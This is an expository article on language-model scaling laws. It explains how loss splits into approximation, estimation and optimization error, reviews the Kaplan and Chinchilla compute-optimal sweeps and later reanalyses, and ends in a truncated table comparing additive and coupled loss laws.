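# Compute-optimal and overtrained language models: which source of error dominates

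## The errors that separate a trained language model from the truth

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a piece of text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next in a large collection of text. The amount of computation this takes depends mostly on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. A dense transformer, the standard architecture in which every weight takes part in processing every token, needs about 6ND arithmetic operations to train.

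A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between training a large model on less text and a smaller one on more. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and found that error is lowest at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Models near that ratio are called compute-optimal. Many developers now "overtrain" small models, training them far past this ratio, because a small model takes less compute to run. A given model's error may come mainly from too few parameters, too little text, or training that did not find the best weights. Knowing which source dominates also matters to the theoretical question of whether a network of a given size can come close to the true distribution of text under some setting of its weights.

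### Loss, entropy and divergence

Write p(y|x) for the true probability that token y follows context x, and q(y|x) for the model's probability. When token y turns up in held-out text, the model's penalty is −ln q(y|x), which is small if the model gave that token a high probability. The average penalty per token is the cross-entropy, or simply the loss, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For a single context it splits exactly into two parts:

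−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The sums run over all possible next tokens. The part that contains only p is the entropy of the next token, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. The other part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p.

Suppose that after some context one token follows three-quarters of the time and another follows the rest of the time. The entropy is 0.562 nats. A model that gives each token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693 nats, so its divergence is the difference, 0.131 nats. Loss also equals entropy plus divergence when all three are averaged over the contexts in the whole body of text. Divergences add up along a sequence, so 0.1 nats per token is 100 nats over a thousand-token document. It therefore matters whether a small error is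 quoted per token or per document.

The entropy of the next token depends on the context available. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) attributes this entropy to information that is relevant to the output but missing from the input. Retrieving a relevant document can therefore lower it without changing the weights. The "truth" that a language model approximates is the distribution of the next token given the context it has, so even a good approximation can still be very uncertain about the next token.

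An evaluator can measure a model's loss but not how much of it is entropy and how much is divergence, since nobody knows the entropy of text. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tried to separate the two by fitting the loss with a constant plus a power law that shrinks as models, data or compute grow. They interpreted the constant as the entropy and the shrinking part as the divergence. For images reduced to 8 by 8 pixels (192 tokens each), the fitted constant was 3.12 nats per token, and the divergence for a billion-parameter model was about 0.02 nats per token. That is under 4 nats of divergence for a whole image against roughly 600 of entropy, and they called such models nearly perfect for these images. For language, they could not extract a meaningful entropy, even from the largest models of the time. Their interpretation also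 assumes, as they state, that a transformer could model the data exactly given unlimited data, and then unlimited size and compute. If that is false, the fitted constant contains some divergence too.

### What a class of models contains

A hypothesis class is the set of distributions that an architecture can express with some setting of its weights. All transformers of a given size and design form one such class. The truth is realizable if the class contains it exactly. Zhao's (2026) monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats realizability as a strong assumption that gives mathematics a clean starting point. Misspecification is more common, meaning that no member of the class is exactly right, though some may be close enough for the purpose.

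The truth is approximately realizable at tolerance ε if some member of the class lies within ε of it in a stated distance. If that distance is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence per token, ε is measured in nats per token. The best-in-class member is the one with the lowest expected loss. Expected loss is the divergence plus the entropy of the truth, and the entropy is the same for every member, so the best-in-class member also has the smallest divergence. The truth is therefore approximately realizable at ε exactly when the best-in-class divergence is at most ε.

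A claim that a model class is approximately realizable, meaning that it nearly contains the truth, must specify the distance used, because that affects whether training will go well. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines next-token prediction under misspecification and measures error by the Hellinger distance between distributions over whole sequences, a bounded measure of how much two distributions differ. By that measure, ordinary training on the log loss can produce a model whose error exceeds that of the best model in the class by a factor that grows at least in proportion to sequence length, even for well-behaved classes, and is infinite in the worst case. Next-token prediction can avoid this amplification if the truth is close to the class in χ²-divergence, a stricter measure that heavily penalizes a model for giving too little probability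 to things that do occur.

Nor does the existence of a good member mean that training finds it.

### Approximation, estimation and optimization error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, give the standard way to take a trained model's shortfall apart. They compare four predictors by expected loss on fresh data: the ideal predictor, the best one in the class, the one in the class with the lowest average loss on the training sample, and the one that the training algorithm actually returns. Each step along this chain adds an error:

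- Approximation error is the loss of the best in the class minus the loss of the ideal predictor.
- Estimation error is the loss of the training-sample minimizer minus the loss of the best in the class.
- Optimization error is the loss of the predictor that training returns minus the loss of the training-sample minimizer.

Fitting a line to a curve illustrates approximation, estimation and optimization error. Let y equal x² plus noise, with x uniform between 0 and 1, and score straight lines by squared error. The best line is y = x − 1/6, which has slope 1 and height 0.333 at the midpoint. Its mean squared distance from the parabola is 1/180, or 0.0056, and this is the approximation error. Suppose the least-squares line through twenty noisy points has slope 1.1 and height 0.35 at the midpoint. The difference adds 0.0011, the estimation error. If gradient descent, which improves the line by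 small repeated corrections, starts from a flat line and stops early, with the height at 0.35 but the slope only at 0.5, it adds 0.0200 of optimization error. More steps would remove the optimization error and more points would reduce the estimation error, but reducing the approximation error requires a different class of functions, such as parabolas.

A larger model class lowers approximation error but tends to raise estimation error, which more examples reduce. Lowering optimization error takes computing time that could have gone to a larger class or more examples. Bottou and Bousquet sort learning problems by whether examples or computing time runs out first. If examples are scarce and time is plentiful, optimization error can be made negligible, which leaves the usual tradeoff between approximation and estimation. If time is scarce, a less precise optimizer can reach lower total error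 by processing more examples. In their analysis, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from one random example at a time, was among the best methods for reaching low loss on new data within a time limit, even though it was among the worst at minimizing training loss. They proved this for convex problems with a fixed class of linear models, so their definitions carry over to transformers but their rates do not.

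Estimation error and optimization error can be hard to interpret separately for large networks. A network with enough parameters can minimize its training loss by memorizing the training text, but it may then predict new text very badly. In that case, the estimation error is very large, and the optimization error is negative because stopping early gives a better model than fully minimizing the training loss. The errors still add up to the correct total, but their separate values are a poor guide to what would improve the model. It is often more useful to ask how far the trained model is from the best in its class, and then which change (more text, more steps, or a better optimizer) would reduce that gap.

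Some authors also use these terms differently. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) splits the loss into irreducible error, an "approximation gap" and a generalization gap. The generalization gap is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. The approximation gap is the training loss minus the irreducible error, so it includes error from imperfect optimization as well as error from the limits of the model class.

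### The loss law and what its data term mixes

For language models most of the evidence about these errors comes through a fitted formula. Hoffmann and colleagues described the final losses of their runs by

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E, A, B, α and β as constants to fit. They read E, the loss floor, as the loss of an ideal model of the data, which should correspond to the entropy of text. They read the size term A/N^α as the shortfall of a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters, which is approximation error. The data term B/D^β then covers the rest: training takes a finite number of steps on a finite sample and does not run to convergence.

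The formula has limited theoretical support. Approximation error in two-layer networks should fall like 1/N^0.5, and known limits on stochastic gradient methods suggest that the data term falls no faster than 1/D^0.5. The fitted exponents, 0.34 for N and 0.28 for D, are both smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues also assumed that the data term does not depend on model size, reasoning that convergence rates of this kind should not depend on dimension. A good fit to measured losses is weak evidence for this interpretation of the terms. For instance, if larger models were harder to optimize, the size term could include part of the resulting error, and the curve might fit just as well.

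Another problem with the data term is that training usually uses each token once, so D sets both the sample size and, for a given batch size, the number of update steps. With batches of half a million tokens, a run on 100 billion tokens takes 200,000 steps and a run on 200 billion takes 400,000. If the longer run has a lower loss, the extra text may have reduced estimation error or the extra steps may have reduced optimization error. Doing more single-pass runs at that batch size cannot separate these two effects.

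The literature accordingly gives the same term different names. Zhao reads it as data-limited estimation error. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) goes almost the other way. It keeps T, the number of tokens processed, apart from D, here the amount of unique data, and builds its law from the sum

a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

in which the terms stand for limited capacity, undertraining and overfitting. Set T equal to D, as in a single pass, and suppose that overfitting is negligible and the whole sum is small. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues comes back, and its data term now derives entirely from undertraining. Single-pass losses are compatible with both names. To choose between them, an experimenter has to break the link between samples and steps, for example by repeating text or by changing the optimizer while the text stays the same.

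Comparing training loss with held-out loss does not show which error dominates. The two are usually very close for language models trained for few passes. In a single pass, each new batch is text the model has not trained on, so the training loss is already an estimate of the loss on new text, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out. The two losses can agree perfectly while the model is still far above the lowest loss in its class and more text would help a good deal. Zhao adds more broadly that a single validation curve does not separate the three errors, because a larger model may have lower approximation error but higher optimization error if nobody adjusts the training recipe, and a new optimizer can lower the loss with no change in N or D.

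### Two meanings of "dominates"

An error may be said to dominate because it is the largest part of the remaining excess loss, or because working to reduce it lowers the loss most per unit of whichever resource the developer is short of. An error can dominate in one sense but not the other. An example is a model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, with its loss estimated using the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted (A = 406.4, B = 410.7 and the exponents above).

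| | Size term | Data term |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss now | 0.162 nats | 0.179 nats |
| Fall in loss from doubling N or D | 0.034 nats | 0.032 nats |
| Increase needed to gain 0.01 nats | 21% more parameters | 23% more tokens |

Although the data term is larger, using extra compute to add parameters lowers the loss more than using it to add data. Doubling either N or D doubles the training compute, so equal percentage increases in the two can be compared directly. A small percentage increase in N lowers the loss in proportion to α times the size term, and the same percentage increase in D lowers it in proportion to β times the data term. Zhao derives from the law that these two products, and therefore the marginal returns, are equal at the compute-optimal point. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the data term at that point is still about 21 percent larger than the size term, even though shifting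 compute toward data would not lower the loss.

The bottom row of the table follows *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025), which uses the same form of law to calculate how many extra parameters or tokens would make up a loss difference of 0.01. The required increase in tokens grows as training goes on. For the same 10-billion-parameter model after 10 trillion tokens, reducing the loss by another 0.01 nats takes about 49 percent more tokens, while the required increase in parameters stays at 21 percent.

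These figures count only training compute. Running a model also takes compute, and a larger model needs more of it each time. A developer who expects heavy use may therefore sensibly keep the model small and train it on more tokens, even when adding parameters would reduce the loss more for the same training compute. A developer who has run out of fresh text cannot reduce the data term this way, however large the term is and however much compute is available.

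The distinction also depends on the size and data terms being added together. Majumdar derives a law in which the larger one determines the excess loss and the smaller one contributes nothing to leading order. If that were right, the larger term would also be the only one worth reducing, except when the two are equal.

Realizability does not depend on either kind of dominance. A class is realizable if it contains the truth, so only approximation error bears on realizability directly. Estimation and optimization error depend on which member of the class training selects. In the example, if the size term is approximation error, the best transformer with 10 billion parameters is at least 0.162 nats per token from the truth. The distance may be larger, because the floor E can include error that no increase in N removes.

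## Training sweeps that fix the compute-optimal ratio

The constants in the loss law come from training sweeps. Researchers train many models with different numbers of parameters, N, and training tokens, D, and find the combination with the lowest loss at each level of training compute, C. They usually report the exponent a in the rule that the best N grows in proportion to C^a. Since C is about 6ND, the best D then grows in proportion to C^(1−a). If a is 0.5, the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every scale. If a is higher, most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. The two best-known sweeps gave 0.73 and 0.50, and nobody had a good explanation for the difference until 2024.

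### Kaplan's sweep and the models that followed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. The training text, about 23 billion tokens, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A standard run took 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 131 billion tokens, so it used the text more than five times. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rose during the first 3,000 steps (the warmup) and then fell to zero along a cosine curve.

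"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that, as training compute C increases, the best parameter count N grows like C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens D like C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. The paper suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." Larger models reached any given loss after fewer steps and fewer tokens, so stopping a large model early took less compute than training a small one until it stopped improving.

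Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their equations conflict at larger scales. Under their split, text grows so slowly with compute that the predicted loss eventually falls below the lowest loss possible under their data law for that much text. The two curves cross at roughly 8.6 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance there, and that the loss at the crossing, 1.7 nats per token, might be the entropy of text. A simpler explanation is that their model-size exponent of 0.73 was too high. In their data law, loss falls as D^−0.095. If D grows as C^0.5, as the later sweep found, loss falls as C^−0.048. This is almost the same as the C^−0.050 in their compute law, so the conflict nearly disappears.

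Developers followed the advice in the meantime. It influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and of several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). Most of the largest dense models of the time, as listed by Hoffmann and colleagues, were trained on about 300 billion tokens whatever their size.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
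|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

### Three ways to find the optimum

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind suspected that the fixed learning-rate schedule had distorted the earlier result. Partway through a schedule planned for 130 billion tokens, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than if the schedule had ended there. Using these intermediate losses therefore makes short training look worse than it is. In their own sweep, they matched the schedule to the length of training. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and analyzed the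 results in three ways.

The first method trains each of a fixed set of model sizes on four schedules, the longest 16 times the shortest, and smooths the loss curves. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, it then identifies the model with the lowest loss and the number of tokens that model had processed. Fitting power laws to these model sizes and token counts gave a = 0.50.

The second method fixes the compute. It uses nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations and trains models of many sizes at each one, so a larger model gets proportionally less text. Plotted against model size, the final losses at each budget form a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest have too little text. A parabola fitted to each curve locates its minimum, and a power law fitted to the nine minima gives the exponent a = 0.49.

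For the third method, DeepMind calculated the optimum from the constants of its fitted loss law, which gave a = 0.46. The best model for Gopher's compute budget had 40 billion parameters according to this fit and 67 billion according to the first method. By both estimates, Gopher was at least four times too large for the compute used to train it.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

To test the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher and was trained on more than four times as much text, using about the same compute. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of test texts. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent.

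This is strong evidence that Gopher was trained on too little text for its size, but the two models also differed in other ways. Chinchilla used the AdamW optimizer instead of Adam, a slightly different tokenizer, and a more precise stored copy of the weights during training. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two optimizer setups on a model with 680 million parameters, Chinchilla's clearly did better, so some of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher probably comes from lower optimization error. They also warned that Chinchilla's training text, which was four times as large as Gopher's, was more likely to include some of the test passages.

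A smaller experiment in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" comes closer to isolating the effect of how compute is split between parameters and training tokens. It compared two models, each trained with a budget of 10^21 operations and the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width. One had 4.74 billion parameters, about the size that Kaplan's law recommends, and the other had 2.80 billion, about the size that the paper's own first method recommends. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

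### The balance at the optimum

The optimum follows from the loss law in a few lines. With compute fixed at C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises. The slope is zero where

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives the balance condition:

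αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The two sides are the marginal returns to parameters and tokens from the earlier example. Solving for N and D gives

N* = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β))

The exponent a, which sets how fast the best model size grows with compute, is therefore β/(α+β). The balance condition makes the size term β/α times as large as the data term, so the size term's share of a compute-optimal model's excess loss above the floor is also a. If a is 0.50, the two terms are equal. If a is 0.73, an additive law would attribute almost three-quarters of the excess to the model's size. The two sweeps' estimates of a therefore differ, in effect, on which error dominates at the optimum.

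At the compute optimum of any smooth law, parameters and text have equal marginal returns by definition, because otherwise moving compute from one to the other would lower the loss. So it is circular to infer that they limit a model equally from the fact that it is compute-optimal. The sweep shows where the optimum is and gives the values of α and β. With α close to β, neither the parameter term nor the text term of the loss is much larger than the other at the optimum.

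### What went wrong in the third method

The third method disagreed with the other two by more than its exponent suggests. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, calculated that the third method's published constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter. The first two methods give about 20, which is also roughly the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The raw data were not public, so they recovered 240 usable points from a figure in the original paper, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its color. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter.

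Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. Hoffmann's team had rounded the data exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the values small enough to trigger its stopping rule. A member of Hoffmann's team confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the published confidence interval for a ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu's team estimated that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

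The table gives the original constants, rounded and unrounded, next to those of the replication. The lower rows show the size and data terms, in nats per token, that each set of constants implies for three models. The first model is the earlier example, with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens.

| | Original, rounded | Original, unrounded | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
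| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens: size term | 0.162 | 0.165 | 0.160 |
| 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens: data term | 0.179 | 0.157 | 0.085 |
| Gopher: size term | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| Gopher: data term | 0.251 | 0.221 | 0.132 |
| Chinchilla: size term | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
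| Chinchilla: data term | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |

For the 10-billion-parameter model, rounding the constants is enough to change which term is larger. The data term is larger with the rounded constants, but the size term is slightly larger with the unrounded ones. With the replication's constants, the size term is almost twice the data term, which makes sense for a model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, five times the compute-optimal ratio.

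Gopher was trained on too little text under every set of constants. Under the original constants, Chinchilla's data term is well above its size term and more text would still have been the better use of compute, but under the replication's constants the model is almost exactly balanced.

The size terms hardly change between columns. The refit cut the data terms by nearly half and raised the floor by 0.12 nats, which is more than either of Chinchilla's other terms in the new fit. Given the formula, the estimated loss due to limited model size is therefore fairly stable, but the estimated loss due to limited data depends heavily on the fitted floor.

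The replication also has weaknesses. Reading losses from colors limited their precision to about 0.01 nats. B is estimated at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, although B and β can vary together without changing the predicted losses much. The exponent a is estimated more precisely, at 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018.

### Why the two sweeps disagreed

Two groups independently explained the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 in 2024. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed that most of it could come from how Kaplan's team counted parameters. Using the model sizes in Hoffmann's paper, they estimated that a model with X non-embedding parameters has about X + 47,491·X^(1/3) total parameters. At around 10 million non-embedding parameters, embeddings make up half the model. In much smaller models, embeddings make up nearly all of it, so the total grows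 roughly as the cube root of X.

This changes the exponent that a sweep measures. Suppose the loss contains the term A/N^α, where N is the total parameter count. For very small models that term falls as X^(−α/3), so an experimenter who counts only X measures a size exponent of α/3. The best X then grows with compute to the power β/(α/3 + β), which is 0.76 with the replication's constants, compared with 0.51 for large models. Pearce and Song simulated loss curves from the law for 20 model sizes spanning Kaplan's range and fitted a single power law to the optimum. The fitted exponent was 0.78 with the replication's constants and 0.74 with the original ones. They also trained five models with up to 4.6 million parameters, and from the same runs got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

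Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's setup as closely as they could, then changed one thing at a time. They used over 900 training runs, with models from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb. They started from 0.88, the exponent that Kaplan's team had found before adjusting for batch size.

| Change, added to the one before except where noted | Exponent a, OpenWebText2 | Exponent a, RefinedWeb |
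|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's setup | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup for smaller models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match learning-rate decay to training length | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer of the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this layer out of both the parameter count and the compute. Omitting it understates the compute by about 10 percent for the larger models in the new sweep and about 90 percent for the smallest.

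The warmup distorted the result differently. It lasted 3,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or about 1.6 billion tokens, which is more than the optimal token count for many small models. Those models had to train past that point to finish the warmup, so the optimal token count looked too high at small compute budgets and seemed to grow too slowly as budgets increased.

The batch size had a similar effect. A model with 10 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, processes 200 million tokens, or about 400 updates at half a million tokens per step. Porian and colleagues found the best values for small models of the batch size, the learning rate and a setting that controls how the optimizer averages past gradients, then extrapolated the trends to larger models.

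Their results rule out most of the explanation Hoffmann's team proposed. Matching the learning-rate decay to the training length lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup reached about 0.50 with no decay at all. Decay did lower the loss considerably, including at larger scales, so a training change can remove a good deal of error while barely changing the best split between model size and data. The warmup and tuning changes did shift the split. They mattered most for small models, where each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats per token. The split Kaplan's sweep found was therefore partly the result of an optimization error that shrank as models grew.

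The two explanations overlap more than they conflict, since both include the last layer's parameters as a cause. Pearce and Song started from the adjusted figure of 0.73 and did not examine the warmup. Porian and colleagues got a similar figure, 0.717, when they kept the tuned optimizer but restored the old counting and warmup.

### How firm the figure of 20 is

The parameter counts in the Chinchilla study are ambiguous. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated them from the published dimensions of 50 models. A standard formula matched none of the reported counts, with gaps of up to 15.2 percent, while a slightly different formula matched 44. They refitted the loss law with the reported counts and with each recalculated set. The compute-optimal ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter in all three fits, and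 fell by only 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute.

The study also tested deliberately distorted parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the best ratio but leaves it constant across budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters makes the best ratio vary with budget, because it changes the counts of small models proportionally more than those of large ones. With shifts of up to 40 million parameters, when the smallest model has 42 million, the fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Leaving out the embeddings distorts the counts in this second way. These results make it unlikely that a counting error produced the figure of 20 tokens per parameter. Because the study reanalyzes the original runs, it provides no evidence about other text or training recipes.

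The minimum is also shallow. With the replication's constants, doubling the optimal model size and halving its training text raises the excess loss by only about 3 percent, or 0.005 nats at Chinchilla's compute budget. Quadrupling the size and quartering the text, roughly the step from Chinchilla to Gopher, raises it by about 13 percent, or 0.02 nats. Developers can therefore miss the optimum by a factor of two with little effect on loss, but locating it experimentally requires very precise loss measurements.

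For the same reason, modest changes in the training text could shift the optimum considerably. In the formula, the best ratio D*/N* is proportional to (B/A)^(2/(α+β)), and the exponent is 2.8 with the replication's constants. If better text lowered B by 10 percent and changed nothing else, the best ratio would fall by about a quarter, from 20 to 15.

The direct evidence on data quality is thin. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their second method on C4, which is web text, and on GitHub code. They got exponents of 0.50 and 0.53, and concluded that the dataset makes little difference as long as training does not repeat it. DeepSeek found a larger effect in 2024. According to Porian and colleagues, DeepSeek measured an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, higher than on its main dataset, and attributed the difference to better text. If so, cleaner data favors larger models with fewer tokens per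 parameter. But Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, since OpenWebText2 has only about 30 billion tokens. Neither group has tested the two explanations against each other, so an effect of data quality on the best ratio is plausible but unproven.

Changes in architecture and training might also move the best ratio. According to Porian and colleagues, a 2024 study of the small MiniCPM models found a best ratio above 20 and credited modeling improvements since Chinchilla. They doubt that explanation, because their own models included most of the same improvements and still came out close to Chinchilla's ratio. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) survey such work in *(Mis)Fitting* and point out that studies differ in the equation they fit, the training setup and the fitting method, any of which can affect the conclusion.

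### The limits of a sweep

L(N, D) is the loss of the best architecture with N parameters after the best possible training on D tokens. Porian and colleagues note that in practice an experimenter tries one configuration for each combination of N and D, and relies on earlier tuning to make it a good one. If that configuration suits some model sizes or token-to-parameter ratios better than others, the sweep will favor them. Their tuning assumed 20 tokens per parameter, which could have steered the result toward 20, but they estimated from their tuning data that the effect was small.

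A sweep can show whether to shift compute toward parameters or text for a given recipe and kind of text. One sweep showed that Gopher needed fewer parameters and more text. Sweeps give much weaker evidence about the absolute size of the errors, because the recipe's shortcomings affect every measurement and the fitted loss floor can absorb some of them.

The results also depend on a long extrapolation. Gopher's compute budget was about 190 times the largest budget used in the second method, and Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at that scale. In their data, the best model size grew slightly more slowly at high compute than a power law predicts, so they warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

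Most runs in a sweep lie fairly near the optimum, so the sweep tests the formula less well at extreme ratios. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs from their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. The formula fitted these runs badly, and some had losses up to 70 percent higher than other models with similar compute. In most comparisons in *Skaling* (2026), the additive formula also extrapolated less accurately than a coupled law, in which the value of extra parameters depends on the amount of text.

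## Whether size and data contribute separately, and where the loss would level off

In an additive loss law, such as the one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the gain from extra parameters is the same however much text the model has seen. The derivative of A/N^α with respect to N does not contain D, so differentiating again with respect to D gives zero:

∂²L/∂N∂D = 0

Any additive law L = f(N) + g(D) + E has a mixed derivative of zero with respect to N and D, whatever the shapes of f and g. If the mixed derivative of the real loss is not zero, no additive law is exactly right, and the part of the loss due to a model's size depends on how much text the model has seen.

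### Signs of an interaction

A handful of runs can show an interaction between model size and data. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary transformers as a baseline for a modified one, tuning the optimizer for each model size and amount of text. The table compares two of the baseline sizes after a single pass over the text, with the larger model's losses interpolated to the smaller model's token counts.

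| Training tokens | Loss, 60 million parameters | Loss, 134 million parameters | Gain from the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 2.81 | 2.66 | 0.15 |
| 2.7 billion | 2.74 | 2.57 | 0.17 |
| 10.9 billion | 2.65 | 2.45 | 0.20 |

The gain in the last column grows by about 30 percent as the text increases eightfold, whereas under an additive law it would be constant. Random variation cannot explain this, since repeating a run with a different seed changed the loss by only about 0.001 nats. The eightfold increase in text lowered the larger model's loss by 0.21 nats and the smaller model's by 0.16.

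Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, found the same kind of interaction on a much larger grid of about 1,000 models. They calculated how much the loss fell each time the number of training tokens, D, rose by a factor of √2. This drop varied systematically with model size, N, as well as with D. Under an additive law it would depend on D alone, because the subtraction cancels every term that depends only on N.

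*Skaling* used 404 of these runs, with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and 1 billion to 512 billion tokens, to estimate the derivatives directly. It fits a small polynomial surface to the runs around each point and takes the derivatives from the coefficients. The mixed derivative was non-zero across the whole grid and mostly negative, so adding parameters and text together usually lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. The loss still looks almost additive, because the marginal value of parameters grows only as D^0.13 and the marginal value of tokens as N^0.07. Ten times the text makes an extra parameter about 35 percent more valuable, and ten times the parameters make an extra token about 17 percent more valuable.

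### A law that couples size and data

To allow for this interaction, *Skaling* adds one exponent to the additive law:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the additive law. With k between 0 and 1 the mixed derivative is negative, and the loss still falls whenever N or D rises. Kaplan's team used a similar coupled law in 2020, but they tied the inner exponents together and included no floor. Adding a product term to the additive law works less well. The term would have to be negative to match the negative mixed derivative, and it would shrink so slowly with N that the predicted loss of a large model trained on little text would rise as the model grew.

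Huang and colleagues write the same law in a form that is easier to interpret. Let X be the excess loss above the floor that a model of this size would still have with unlimited text, and Y the excess that an unlimited model would still have with this much text. The actual excess is then

(X^q + Y^q)^(1/q), where q = 1/k

As q increases, the result approaches the larger of X and Y, which is the law Majumdar derives. The table gives the total excess in nats for two pairs of values. The coupled columns use the exponent fitted to the 404 runs and the one Huang and colleagues fitted.

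| | Additive (q = 1) | k = 0.41 (q = 2.4) | q = 3.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0.10, Y = 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.120 |
| X = 0.10, Y = 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.107 | 0.102 |

With strong coupling, the scarcer resource determines most of the loss. In the bottom row with q = 3.75, unlimited parameters would lower the loss by 0.052 nats, while unlimited text would lower it by only 0.002. If the model already had unlimited parameters, unlimited text would lower the loss by 0.050 nats, so the share of the excess loss due to limited data depends on which limit is removed first.

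Bottou and Bousquet's scheme settles the order by counting approximation error first. If training on unlimited text would find the best weights and E is the entropy, then X is the approximation error, and the other two errors make up the rest of the excess loss. At the compute-optimal point, X and Y are about equal if α and β are. Approximation error is then half the excess under the additive law, about 75 percent with k = 0.41 and 83 percent with q = 3.75. So the same compute-optimal model can look evenly balanced or mostly limited by its size, depending on the form of the law.

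### How well the coupled law predicts

*Skaling* compares the additive and coupled laws on several sets of runs, including a new grid of 134 runs at Meta with up to 4.9 billion parameters and 316 billion tokens. The table gives the fitted k and the average percentage error in predicting loss, both for models larger than those in the fit and for models trained on more text.

| Runs | Fitted k | Larger models: additive | Larger models: coupled | More text: additive | More text: coupled |
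|---|---|---|---|---|---|
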